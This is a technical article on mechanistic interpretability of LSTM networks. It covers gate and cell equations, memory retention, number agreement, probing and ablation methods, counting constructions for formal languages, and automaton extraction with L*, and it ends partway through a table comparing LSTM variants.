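# Mechanistic interpretability of LSTM networks: reading gates and memory cells

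## The LSTM cell and what counts as explaining it

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a kind of recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed it in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) for tasks in which an output depends on an input from many steps earlier. Levy, Lee and colleagues described it in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) as the de facto standard recurrent network for language processing.

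Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network does from its weights, which training fixes, and its internal states, which change with every input. Researchers who study LSTMs this way mostly want to know what a trained network stores in memory, for how long, and how it uses that information afterwards. The LSTM's separate store, with explicit controls for keeping, writing and reading, helps answer these questions, but less than it seems to, because of how the update rule works.

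### One step of the network

An LSTM layer carries two vectors forward. The cell state $c$ is the long-lived store (some newer recurrent models carry a matrix instead). The hidden state $h$ is a filtered copy of the cell state, and the rest of the network sees only this copy. At step $t$ the layer takes the current input $x_t$ and its own previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and computes four vectors from them:

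$$f_t = \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_{gx}x_t + W_{gh}h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are the learned weights. The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ squashes it into the range from -1 to 1. The first three vectors are the forget gate, the input gate and the output gate. The fourth, $g_t$, is the candidate, the value on offer for writing. The layer then updates its two states:

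$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

These products are elementwise. A unit is one coordinate of the layer, with its own cell value, hidden value, candidate and three gates. If a unit's cell holds 0.5, and $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.2$, $g = -1$ and $o = 0.5$, the old value shrinks to 0.45 and the update adds -0.2, leaving 0.25 in the cell. The other units receive its hidden value, $0.5 \tanh(0.25)$, or about 0.12.

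The last two equations act on each unit separately. A unit's cell value reaches the rest of the layer only through $h$, so while its output gate is near 0, the unit can hold a value that is hidden from the rest of the network. The value may stay hidden for many steps and take effect only when the gate opens. The forget and input gates are independent of each other, so a unit can keep its old value in full and add to it in the same step. The cell value therefore has no upper limit, but $h$ does because it depends on the $\tanh$ of the cell value, which is above 0.999 for cell values of both 5 and 6.

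The tutorial *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015) describes variants of this design. One adds "peephole" connections, which give the gates the cell state as a direct input. Another couples the forget and input gates, so that a unit writes only as much as it erases. A claim about one version may not hold for another.

### Why the cell adds, and why it forgets

The additive update was designed to fix a problem in training. A recurrent network learns by passing an error signal backwards through the steps of the sequence. At each step, the signal is multiplied by the connection weight times the slope of the unit's squashing function. Over many steps, the signal blows up if these factors exceed 1 in size and vanishes if they are below 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that the slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, so the signal shrinks along any path whose weights stay below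 4.0 in absolute value. With a weight of 2, each step at least halves the signal, and after 20 steps less than a millionth remains. Larger weights do not generally help, because they push the unit into the flat part of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

Their remedy starts from the one case in which the factor is exactly 1: a linear unit connected to itself with a weight of 1.0. They called this the constant error carousel. By itself such a unit is hard to train, since the same incoming weight must let relevant inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out, and the same outgoing weight must both deliver the stored value and stop it from disturbing other units at the wrong time. The input and output gates separate these jobs. In today's notation the 1997 update was

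$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

with no forget gate at all.

In one of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's tests, each sequence began with one of two symbols, continued with the same 99 other symbols, and ended by repeating the first. To predict the last symbol, the network had to remember the first for 100 steps. Ordinary recurrent networks failed in every trial under both of the standard training methods tested. An LSTM succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 training sequences on average. The LSTM also solved a harder version with random distractors and gaps of at least 1,000 steps.

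When a cell only adds to its stored value, the value drifts away from zero if most writes have the same sign. The $\tanh$ then flattens and the error signal vanishes. To counter this, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started training with the input gates nearly closed. They also reset the network's activations after every sequence. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) studied input with no marked sequence ends, where an external reset is impossible and the state may grow without limit until the network breaks down. They added the forget gate so that a cell could learn to reset itself. On continual versions of standard benchmark problems, every algorithm they reviewed, including the original LSTM, failed, while the LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

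The forget gate brings back some of the decay that the 1997 design removed. With $f_t$ in the update, each step back along the cell multiplies the error signal by $f_t$. So $f_t$ affects both how much of a memory survives and how well the network can learn to use it.

### The cell as a sum of past writes

Putting the update for $c_{t-1}$ into the update for $c_t$ gives

$$c_t = i_t g_t + f_t\, i_{t-1} g_{t-1} + f_t f_{t-1}\, c_{t-2}.$$

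Repeating the substitution back to an empty cell, $c_0 = 0$, gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k\Big)\, i_j\, g_j.$$

Each step $j$ writes the amount $i_j g_j$ to the cell. By step $t$, that amount has been multiplied by the forget gates from steps $j+1$ through $t$, whose product is the retention product. If a unit writes 0.8 and its next two forget gates are 0.9 and 0.5, the retention product is 0.45 and the cell still holds 0.36 from that write. A single forget gate near 0 erases almost everything written earlier, whatever the other gates were.

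Levy and colleagues put this sum at the centre of their account of why LSTMs work, and compared it with attention, which other networks use to take weighted sums over earlier positions. Unlike attention, an LSTM has a separate set of weights for every unit, and the weights on a past write can only shrink with time, which favours nearby words. The weights also need not add up to 1, so the total can grow with the length of the sequence.

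If a unit's forget gate stays at a constant value $f$, a write shrinks to $f^n$ of its size after $n$ steps, and its half-life is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln f}.$$

At $f = 0.9$ this is 6.6 steps, at $f = 0.99$ it is 69, and at $f = 0.999$ about 693. The last two gates would look the same on a plot running from 0 to 1, but the first unit loses half its content within a few sentences, while the second could hold most of its content across a page. When a gate is nearly saturated, meaning that it stays close to 0 or 1, a small error in reading it causes a large error in the estimate of memory.

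Gate values in trained networks change from step to step, so researchers often summarise a unit by its average gate value. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) did this for a language model that Merity and colleagues had trained on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text. More than 90% of the estimated time scales were under 10 steps, and none exceeded 150. The average can overstate retention but cannot understate it, because a product of $n$ gate values is never larger than the $n$th power of their mean. For example, a gate that sits at 0.99 for 99 steps and at 0 for one has a mean of about 0.98, which suggests a half-life of 34 steps, but the single 0 erases everything the cell had stored before it.

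### Why the sum is not yet an explanation

The unrolled sum is an identity that holds for every LSTM, trained or untrained, on any input, so it does not by itself explain why a particular network wrote a particular value and kept it.

A more serious problem is that the terms are not independent. The gates and the candidate at step $j$ depend on $h_{j-1}$, which depends on all earlier inputs. Suppose the first word of a sentence changes the hidden state in a way that opens a unit's input gate at the fifth word. By the tenth word, the unit's forget gate may have erased what the cell stored at the first word. The first term in the sum is then close to 0, even though the fifth term is large only because of the first word. Anyone who reads the sum as a list of what each word contributed will credit only the fifth word.

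Information can also persist after the retention product has fallen to practically 0. Consider a single unit whose forget gate is practically 0, whose other two gates are practically 1, and whose candidate is $\tanh(5h_{t-1})$. The unit discards its old cell value at every step, but if $h$ is 0.76, the candidate is 0.999 and the new $h$ is again 0.76. A starting value of -0.76 maintains itself in the same way. These two values are fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged, so the unit can hold one bit for as long as it runs by rewriting it at each step. The half-life formula would give this unit a memory of less than one step.

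How often trained networks do this is an empirical question. The thesis *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites two theoretical analyses, one by Can and colleagues and one by Ohno and Kumagai, in which the forget gate plays the main role in setting an LSTM's time scale under fairly general conditions. The retention product is therefore a sensible first estimate of how long a unit retains information, but it is not a bound.

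Levy and colleagues removed the dependence by changing the architecture. In their most restricted model, the gates and the candidate depend only on the current word, so each write depends on one word and each retention product depends on the words since. For that model, the sum does show how context enters the cell. But they had to train new networks to get this property, and an ordinary LSTM isn't guaranteed to have it.

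### A test case: number agreement

Much of the work on LSTM language models uses one small piece of English grammar. A present-tense verb takes the number of its subject, even when another noun stands in between:

*The keys to the cabinet are on the table.*

The verb must be plural because *keys* is plural. A network that matched the verb only to the latest noun, *cabinet*, would choose *is*. In linguistics, an attractor is a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. The word has a different meaning in the study of dynamics.

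Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a test called number agreement, in which the network reads a sentence up to the verb and has to choose singular or plural. They drew about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM of only 50 units on 9% of them. It erred on 0.83% of the test cases. This overstates the network's ability because most sentences are easy, and even a version that saw only the common nouns erred on just 4.2%. When the last intervening noun differed in number from the subject, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four such nouns in a row, its error rate reached 17.6%, while the noun-only versions did worse than chance.

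That network was trained specifically on the verb's number. In the same paper, a language model, which learns only to predict the next word, did worse than chance on the harder cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough. But according to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues showed in 2018 that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction reach high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Their test compares the probabilities the model gives to the singular and plural forms of the verb.

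The task suits interpretability because the network has to remember only one bit, from a known word, across a known stretch of distraction, to a known later word. Correct answers don't show how it does this. A single unit might write "plural" at *keys*, keep its forget gate near 1, keep its input gate shut at *cabinet*, and open its output gate before the verb. *Understanding LSTM Networks* explains the gates with a similar example, in which the cell stores the gender of the current subject and drops it when a new subject arrives, but the example is a teaching device and comes with no measurements. Many units could instead share the bit, the network could rewrite it at each step, or it could follow a cruder rule such as "agree with the first noun", which also gives the correct verb in the sentence about the keys and the cabinet.

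### Presence, use and computation

The question "how does the network remember the subject's number?" combines three questions, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the next. The first is whether the number is present in the internal state when the verb comes. The second is whether the network uses the number stored there to choose the verb. The third is how the weights write the number into the state, protect it and turn it into a choice of verb.

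A probe tests whether information is present in a network's internal states. It is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from those states. If a probe can tell from $c_t$ whether the subject was singular or plural, on sentences it did not train on, then the state contains that information in a form the probe can extract. The network may still not use it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Even a simple linear probe can pick up such leftovers, so its success does not show that the network uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review, records a common view that a simple linear probe finds features the network uses, while a more complex one may infer features it does not. Only the second half of that view, the warning about complex probes,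 seems right to me.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which the state encodes the correct label but the model's answer doesn't depend on it. The label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state is an exact copy of $Z$. The model scores answer 0 as 0 and answer 1 as $Z - 2$. The second score is always -2 or -1, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the state is therefore always right, while the model is right half the time. The second score still reveals the label, so anyone claiming that the model uses the label has to specify whether they mean in its scores or in its answer.

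To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene in the network. Ablation removes a unit, weight or stored value from a trained network and measures what changes. If deleting one unit ruins agreement across *to the cabinet* and leaves other predictions alone, the network was relying on that unit. (Levy and colleagues also use "ablation" for training a new network without a part, which is a different experiment because the new network may find another way to do the task.) Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described two behaviors in 1997 that can make ablation results misleading. Two cells may store the same information, so removing either one could do no harm. Early in training, a network also tends to use cells as constant offsets for other units, and removing such a cell would hurt performance even though it never stored anything about earlier inputs.

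Patching replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another. After *The keys to the cabinet*, one could insert a unit's cell value from *The key to the cabinet* and see whether the model's preference moves from *are* to *is*. This tests what the unit encodes more directly than deleting its value does. However, patching is informative only when it replaces part of the state. Earlier inputs affect an LSTM's later predictions only through $c$ and $h$, so swapping both in every layer necessarily reproduces the other run's predictions.

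Attribution divides an output among the inputs that led to it, for example by giving *keys* a share of the network's preference for *are*. It also gives evidence about which words the network uses, but the shares depend on the rule for splitting credit, and gates make credit hard to split. If the word *to* contributes by closing the input gate so that *cabinet* is not written to the cell, different rules will give *to* different amounts of credit.

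None of these methods shows how the weights do it. That requires tracing which weights make plural nouns push a candidate upwards, which inputs close the input gate at the next noun, what keeps the forget gate near 1, and how the stored value reaches the scores for *is* and *are*. Recordings of the gates can suggest such an account, and theory can show that some setting of the weights would carry it out, but confirming that this network works that way requires examining its trained weights. A good account should also predict mistakes. Linzen and colleagues found 25% errors when a relative clause with one misleading noun lacked its opening word, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are*, against 9.9% when a word such as *that* introduced the clause. Someone who had worked out the mechanism should be able to explain from the weights why omitting that word raises the error rate so much.

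## What the equations allow: counting, finite automata and tasks with known answers

A researcher can find out what an LSTM is able to store by setting its weights by hand, without training it, and checking that they work. The usual test problems are formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule. A standard example is $a^nb^n$, the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. The right answer is known for every string, whatever its length, and theorists can work out how much memory the task needs. For $a^nb^n$, the network has to store the number of a's, which has no upper limit.

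### A counter in one cell

One LSTM unit can hold this number. Set its forget gate and input gate to 1 at every step, and let the candidate be +1 for an *a* and -1 for a *b*. The cell update then becomes

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + 1 \ \text{ on } a, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} - 1 \ \text{ on } b.$$

The cell takes the values 1, 2, 1 and 0 as it reads *aabb*. Weights that produce this are easy to write down. A bias of 20, with no other weights, holds a gate within about two billionths of 1, and candidate weights of 20 for *a* and -20 for *b* give candidate values even closer to +1 and -1.

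If the output gate is also 1, the other units receive $\tanh(c_t)$. This is 0 for a count of 0 and 0.76 for a count of 1, but it flattens out for larger counts, so zero is easy to distinguish from other counts, while 6 is hard to distinguish from 7. For $a^nb^n$, the counter only needs to show whether the count is zero, but a second unit has to record whether an *a* ever came after a *b*, because the count also ends at 0 on *abab*.

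Reading out the answer raises another difficulty. A single linear threshold can test whether a count is above or below some value, but it can't test for exactly 0, because positive and negative counts both have to fail. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, got round this with a counter that stops at zero. The forget gate, output gate and candidate are as before, but the input gate now depends on the previous count:

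$$i_t = \sigma(10N h_{t-1} + N) \ \text{ on } a, \qquad i_t = \sigma(10N h_{t-1} - N) \ \text{ on } b,$$

where $N$ is a large number. The gate always opens for an *a*. When a *b* arrives and the count is 0, the gate receives $-N$ and closes, so the cell stays at 0. If the count is at least 1, $h_{t-1}$ is at least 0.76, the gate receives at least $6.6N$ and opens, and the cell loses 1. A second unit holds any surplus of b's, for example by adding 1 whenever a *b* arrives while the first count is 0, and a third records a misplaced *a*. None of the three values can be negative, so the string is correct exactly when their sum is not above 0, which one threshold can test.

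### When the gates are not quite saturated

These constructions need gates at 1, and a gate that is only slightly lower spoils the count. Suppose the forget gate is 0.99 and the cell still adds a full 1 for each *a*. After $n$ a's it holds

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{1 - 0.99}.$$

For $n = 100$ this is 63.4 instead of 100, and the cell can never exceed 100 however many a's follow. The b's then bring the count to zero too soon, at about the 49th b, and after 100 b's it is at -40.2. A network that accepts a string when this cell is near 0 would reject the correct string and accept one with about half the b's missing.

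With a forget gate $f$, the string $a^nb^n$ leaves the cell at $-(1-f^n)^2/(1-f)$. This is roughly $-n^2(1-f)$ while the error is small, so the error grows with the square of the length. For the cell to finish within half a unit of zero, $1-f$ must be below about 0.00005 for $n = 100$ and 0.0000005 for $n = 1000$. Training on strings of up to 100 a's does little to push $f$ close enough to 1 for $n = 1000$, so a network can count almost perfectly in training and still fail on longer strings.

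### Why LSTMs can count and GRUs cannot

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM with one state vector instead of two. Its update is

$$h_t = z_t h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) u_t,$$

where the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the new value $u_t$ between -1 and 1. The result is a weighted average of the old state and the new value, so it can never leave the range from -1 to 1. An LSTM can keep all of the old value and add to it, but a GRU has to give up some of the old value to make room for the new one.

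*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) bases its argument on this difference. Older proofs showed that recurrent networks can simulate any computer, but they assume infinitely precise numbers and unlimited computing time. One of them stores a stack of symbols in the digits of a single number, and a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 symbols this way. Weiss and colleagues instead considered networks with finite precision that take one step per input symbol, as networks do in practice.

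Under these limits an LSTM can act as a simplified counter machine. Such a machine combines a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them on each symbol, with some number $k$ of counters that it can test only for zero. Each counter takes one cell, and four gate settings provide all the operations:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
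| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Keep | 1 | 0 | any |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

All these settings lie at the ends of the gates' ranges, where large weights can hold them steady. A GRU could count within a limited range, but only by holding its gate at precise intermediate values, which are harder to find and maintain. The LSTM variant that couples the forget and input gates cannot count without bound in a single cell, for the same reason a GRU cannot.

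Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, turned this into a general method. He multiplied all the weights of a network by a number $N$ and let $N$ grow without limit, which pushes every gate to 0 or 1 and every candidate to -1 or 1. The result is now called a saturated network, though Merrill first called it asymptotic. At each step, a saturated LSTM cell keeps or erases its old value and then adds -1, 0 or 1. After $n$ steps the cell holds a whole number between $-n$ and $n$, so $k$ cells have at most $(2n+1)^k$ joint values. A unit in a saturated GRU can hold only -1, 0 or 1, so $k$ units have at most $3^k$ joint values, however long the string is. The saturated GRU is therefore a finite automaton, and the saturated LSTM is strictly more powerful.

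The same count shows that the LSTM cannot recognize strings of arbitrary length made of a's and b's, then a marker, then the first part in reverse. To check the second part, the machine needs a different internal configuration for every possible first part, and there are $2^n$ first parts of length $n$. A machine with three states and one counter has at most $3(2n+1)$ configurations. For $n = 6$ that is 39 configurations for 64 first parts, so at least two first parts leave the machine in the same configuration, and it must give the same answer for both, whatever follows. Adding counters only raises the length at which this happens, because the number of configurations still grows as a power of $n$, and $2^n$ eventually exceeds any such power.

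Unbounded counting is an idealisation. Any network with a fixed number of bits per unit has finitely many states, and *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite automata recognise. Merrill's analysis lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a cell that counts by ones stops increasing at $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million. The strings in these experiments are far shorter than that, and imprecise gates cause errors at much lower counts.

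### What the gates gain from reading the hidden state

Levy and colleagues' most restricted model kept the hidden state out of the gates. Merrill and colleagues studied a similar architecture, the quasi-recurrent network, whose gates depend only on the last few inputs and not on the hidden state. They proved that this restriction reduces what the network can compute.

Their example is the language of strings that begin with $a^nb^n$, for some $n$ of at least 1, and continue in any way. An LSTM can recognise it because its gates can respond when the count returns to zero, store that fact in another cell and protect it from later input. A saturated network whose gates depend only on the current letter ends in the same state for *aabbabab*, which is in the language, and *aababbab*, which is not, so no classifier that uses only the final state can separate them. The two strings contain the same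 number of each letter, so any cell that only adds and subtracts ends at the same value. A cell that resets on *a* or on *b* also ends at the same value, because its last reset falls within the final two letters, which are the same in both strings. A longer window doesn't help, because the same problem occurs with longer strings.

Merrill and colleagues then trained ordinary, unsaturated networks on 100,000 strings of up to 64 letters and tested them on lengths up to 2,048. Their first results used a weaker quasi-recurrent network than the one in the theory, so they ran the tests again. In the corrected results, the LSTM did about as well as a two-layer quasi-recurrent network at every length, and the one-layer version did worse. The theory predicts this order because the gates in a second layer can use counts from the first.

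### Nested brackets with a depth limit

Counters are not enough for nested brackets of several types. After "([" the next closing bracket must be "]", and after "[(" it must be ")", but a counter for each type would hold the same numbers in both cases. The network has to store the order of the open brackets, as a stack does. An LSTM cannot do this for unlimited depth, for the same reason as with the reversed strings.

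*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) limits the depth of nesting. Its language, Dyck-$(k,m)$, contains the well-nested strings with $k$ types of bracket and at most $m$ brackets open at once. Such a limit suits human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep.

A finite automaton can handle Dyck-$(k,m)$ with one state for each possible list of open brackets, but a network that gives every such state its own unit becomes absurdly large. For $k = 100{,}000$ and $m = 3$ it would need about $10^{20}$ units. Hewitt and colleagues proved that an LSTM can store the brackets as a stack of $m$ entries, with a compact code for each type, in

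$$3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$$

units. For the same $k$ and $m$ this gives 150. The weights from the hidden state to the candidate are all zero in this construction, so the hidden state affects the cells only through the gates. Their best construction for a simple recurrent network, without gates, needs twice as many units.

No design can use far fewer units. There are $k^m$ possible full stacks, and each needs its own internal state. A network of $d$ units with $p$ bits each has $2^{dp}$ states, so $d$ must be at least $m \log_2 k / p$. The proof that an LSTM can manage with about this many requires gates that reach exactly 0 and 1. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic makes this requirement less artificial, because the logistic function becomes exactly 1 once its input passes about 17.

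The result applies to number agreement if each subject is treated as an opening bracket of type "singular" or "plural" and its verb as the matching closing bracket. Agreement nested three deep then corresponds to Dyck-$(2,3)$, for which the formula gives 6 units. The network of Linzen and colleagues had 50. Subjects in English are harder to identify than brackets, so 6 units might not be enough, but that network's errors are unlikely to come from a lack of capacity to store whether each subject is singular or plural.

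### What trained networks learn

Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on $a^nb^n$ and related languages in 2001. According to *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018), Gers and Schmidhuber examined the cells and gates and found that the networks counted up and down at particular places in the strings. Researchers have also found counting cells in language and translation models, but with a formal language they know in advance what the cell should count.

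Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one layer of 10 units, on $a^nb^n$ strings with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM handled these strings well up to $n = 256$. Beyond that it rejected the correct string and accepted one with an extra *b*. The GRU began accepting strings with an extra *b* at $n = 39$, well inside its training range, though it still accepted the correct strings up to $n = 198$. On 1,000 random test strings with $n$ up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. For $a^nb^nc^n$, which needs two counters, training went up to $n = 50$, and the LSTM stayed accurate until about $n = 100$. Plots show two clear counters in the LSTM's cells but nothing as easy to read in the GRU.

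The LSTM accepted strings with too many b's, whereas a leaking forget gate alone would bring the count to zero too early and make the network accept strings with too few. Weiss and colleagues explain that the gates were not fully saturated, so the cell might rise by 0.99 for each *a* and fall by only 0.98 for each *b*. At those values the cell is half a unit too high after 50 pairs, and an extra *b* brings it closer to zero. On a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, the counting is still visible in the cells even though the network gives the wrong answer.

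One of Merrill's results fits the theory less well. He trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next letter in strings of the form $a^nb^nc$, with $n$ between 5 and 1,000, and tested them with $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200. The LSTM, the GRU and a simple recurrent network all scored at least 99.9%. He suggested that Weiss and colleagues' GRU had failed because the task is harder to learn from accept-or-reject training, not because a GRU lacks the memory.

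He then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the LSTM's cell state and to the other networks' hidden states. The LSTM still scored 99.9%, but the GRU fell to 53.9% and the simple network to 49.9%. This is unsurprising because a GRU needs steps smaller than 0.001, about a hundredth of the noise, to count to 2,200 in equal steps between -1 and 1, while an LSTM can count in steps of 1. The claim that GRUs cannot count is therefore true of saturated GRUs and roughly true of noisy ones, but ordinary trained GRUs can count over a long range.

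Merrill's accuracy scores could also miss a count that was off by two or three. A test string has more than 4,000 letters, so a network with 99.9% accuracy could still make about four wrong predictions per string. Accuracy on the final *c* doesn't show whether a network is counting either, because a network can reach 100% by predicting *c* all the way through the b's. This accuracy stayed at 100% for all the noisy networks, including the two that had stopped counting.

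Other tests also indicate that LSTMs learn to count more readily than they learn to store order. Hewitt and colleagues cite *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Belinkov and colleagues, 2019) as part of the evidence that LSTMs learn languages that require counters. The same body of work indicates that LSTMs don't learn to match several types of brackets nested to unlimited depth. But in a preliminary study, Hewitt and colleagues found that LSTMs of the sizes their theory predicts extrapolate well when the depth is limited.

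A network with enough memory for a task may not learn to use it. Merrill trained networks to reverse binary strings of about 10 digits and tested them on strings of about 50. An LSTM with 10 hidden units scored 94.0% on short strings and 51.6% on long ones. With attention added, which in theory gives the network ample memory, it scored 100% on short strings and 51.7% on long ones.

Even for $a^nb^n$, training seems to miss the exact solution. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes a hand-built LSTM that gets every string right for $n$ from 1 to 1,500 and is provably correct for any $n$. Weights for perfect counting therefore exist, but the network that Weiss and colleagues trained fails when $n$ exceeds 256. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) criticises many studies for reporting success on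 strings somewhat longer than the training strings without explaining why the networks stop generalising where they do. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) still uses tests of this kind, comparing a new architecture with an ordinary LSTM on a set of formal languages.

### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Plotting the cells works well when a network has ten units and one of them counts. Another approach is to look for a finite automaton that gives the same answers as the network, without examining individual units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this with L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from a teacher. The teacher must answer membership queries, about whether a given string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton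 is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must also return a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

The trained network can answer membership queries by reading the string. Equivalence queries are much harder, so Weiss and colleagues used an approximation. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) shows that comparing an automaton with a recurrent network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and argues that the proof extends to LSTMs.

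One of the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that researchers often use as tests, consists of the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of each digit. The correct automaton has four states, one for each combination of odd and even. A network that has learned this language perfectly accepts the empty string and 00, and rejects 0, 1 and 01. From these answers, L\* builds an automaton with two states, "accept" and "reject". Either digit leads from "accept" to "reject", a 0 leads back, and a 1 leaves the automaton in "reject".

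This automaton rejects 11, which the network accepts. Given that counterexample, L\* checks what happens when a 1 follows each of the strings it has tried. The network rejects 01 but accepts 11, so the strings 0 and 1 need separate states. The new automaton has three states and misclassifies 010. Given this second counterexample, L\* proposes the right automaton, which has four states.

To find counterexamples such as 11, the method divides the network's state space into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. At first, a single region covers the whole space. The method then explores the two automata side by side, starting with the shortest strings. In the example, the empty string and 0 lead to different states of the proposed automaton but fall in the same region, so at least one of the two automata must be wrong. The method runs both strings through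 the network, which accepts the empty string and rejects 0, as the proposed automaton does. The region is therefore too coarse, and the method splits it. If the search later reaches 11, the network and the proposed automaton classify it differently, and the method returns 11 to L\* as a counterexample.

In most splits, a classifier draws a boundary around one state vector to separate it from others in the region, which adds one new region. The first split is deliberately much larger, because a coarse partition can match a small but wrong automaton and end the search too soon. It cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most, producing up to 1,024 regions.

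For GRUs trained on the seven Tomita grammars, the method recovered each correct automaton in under two seconds. The LSTM tests used random languages whose automata had 5 or 10 states, with three networks for each of nine settings and a 30-second limit. In seven settings, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on more than 99.7% of test strings on average, even at length 1,000. In the other two, average agreement was between 91% and 94%. In one of those two, the method had wrongly accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language. Across the LSTM tests and a matching set of GRU tests, 36 of 54 runs recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. An older method, which cuts every dimension of the state space in half, failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on GRUs trained on similar languages and often produced more than 60,000 states.

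No finite automaton can correctly recognize brackets of one type nested to any depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM on strings with brackets nested up to 11 deep. L\* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automaton was correct up to depth 8 and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. When random sampling was used to find counterexamples instead, the automata reached only depth 3.

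The search also finds mistakes that ordinary tests miss. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method soon showed that it accepted *25.net*, which has no @ sign. The method did not extract a useful automaton from this network. The last one it produced had 134 states and matched the network on the training strings little better than chance. L\* adds a state only when the network's answers require it, so a large automaton suggests that the network has learned something more complicated than the intended rule.

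Another LSTM had to recognise strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among other characters. It too made no errors on its training and test sets. L\* produced the correct automaton for the language after 9.5 seconds, and stopping there would have suggested that the network had learned the rule. After another 85 seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted *aca11*, which contains no digit above 1. Even when the method finishes, it cannot rule out such errors, because agreement between the automaton and the partition does not prove that either matches the network.

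Even an automaton that matched the network perfectly would reveal little about what individual cells do. The method treats the network's whole state as one vector (400 numbers for an LSTM with two layers of 100 units), and the boundaries it draws don't identify which units matter. For example, to recognize brackets of one type nested at most three deep, one LSTM could count the open brackets in a single cell, and another could use three cells, one for each level. Both would yield the same automaton, with a state for each depth from 0 to 3 and one for rejected strings. Removing the counting cell from the first network would ruin its performance on almost every string, but removing the third-level cell from the second would affect only strings that reach depth 3.

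## Networks retrained without a gate or with fixed time scales

One way to find out which parts of the LSTM cell a network needs is to change the cell's design, train new networks and compare their scores with those of ordinary LSTMs. An automaton extracted from a trained LSTM doesn't show which parts are needed.

### Removing one part at a time

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, started from an LSTM with peephole connections and built eight variants, each with a single change. They trained all nine designs to label short frames of speech with one of 61 sounds, to transcribe handwriting from pen movements, and to predict the next step in Bach chorales. For each design and task they ran 200 trials with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the number of units. This made 5,400 runs and took about 15 years of processor time. They then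 compared the best 20 trials of each variant with the best 20 of the standard design:

| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate fixed at 1 | worse | worse | worse |
| No $\tanh$ on the cell value | worse | worse | worse |
| Input gate fixed at 1 | worse | worse | no clear change |
| Output gate fixed at 1 | worse | worse | no clear change |
| No $\tanh$ on the candidate | worse | worse | no clear change |
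| Gates also read all previous gate values | no clear change | no clear change | worse |
| Forget and input gates coupled | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
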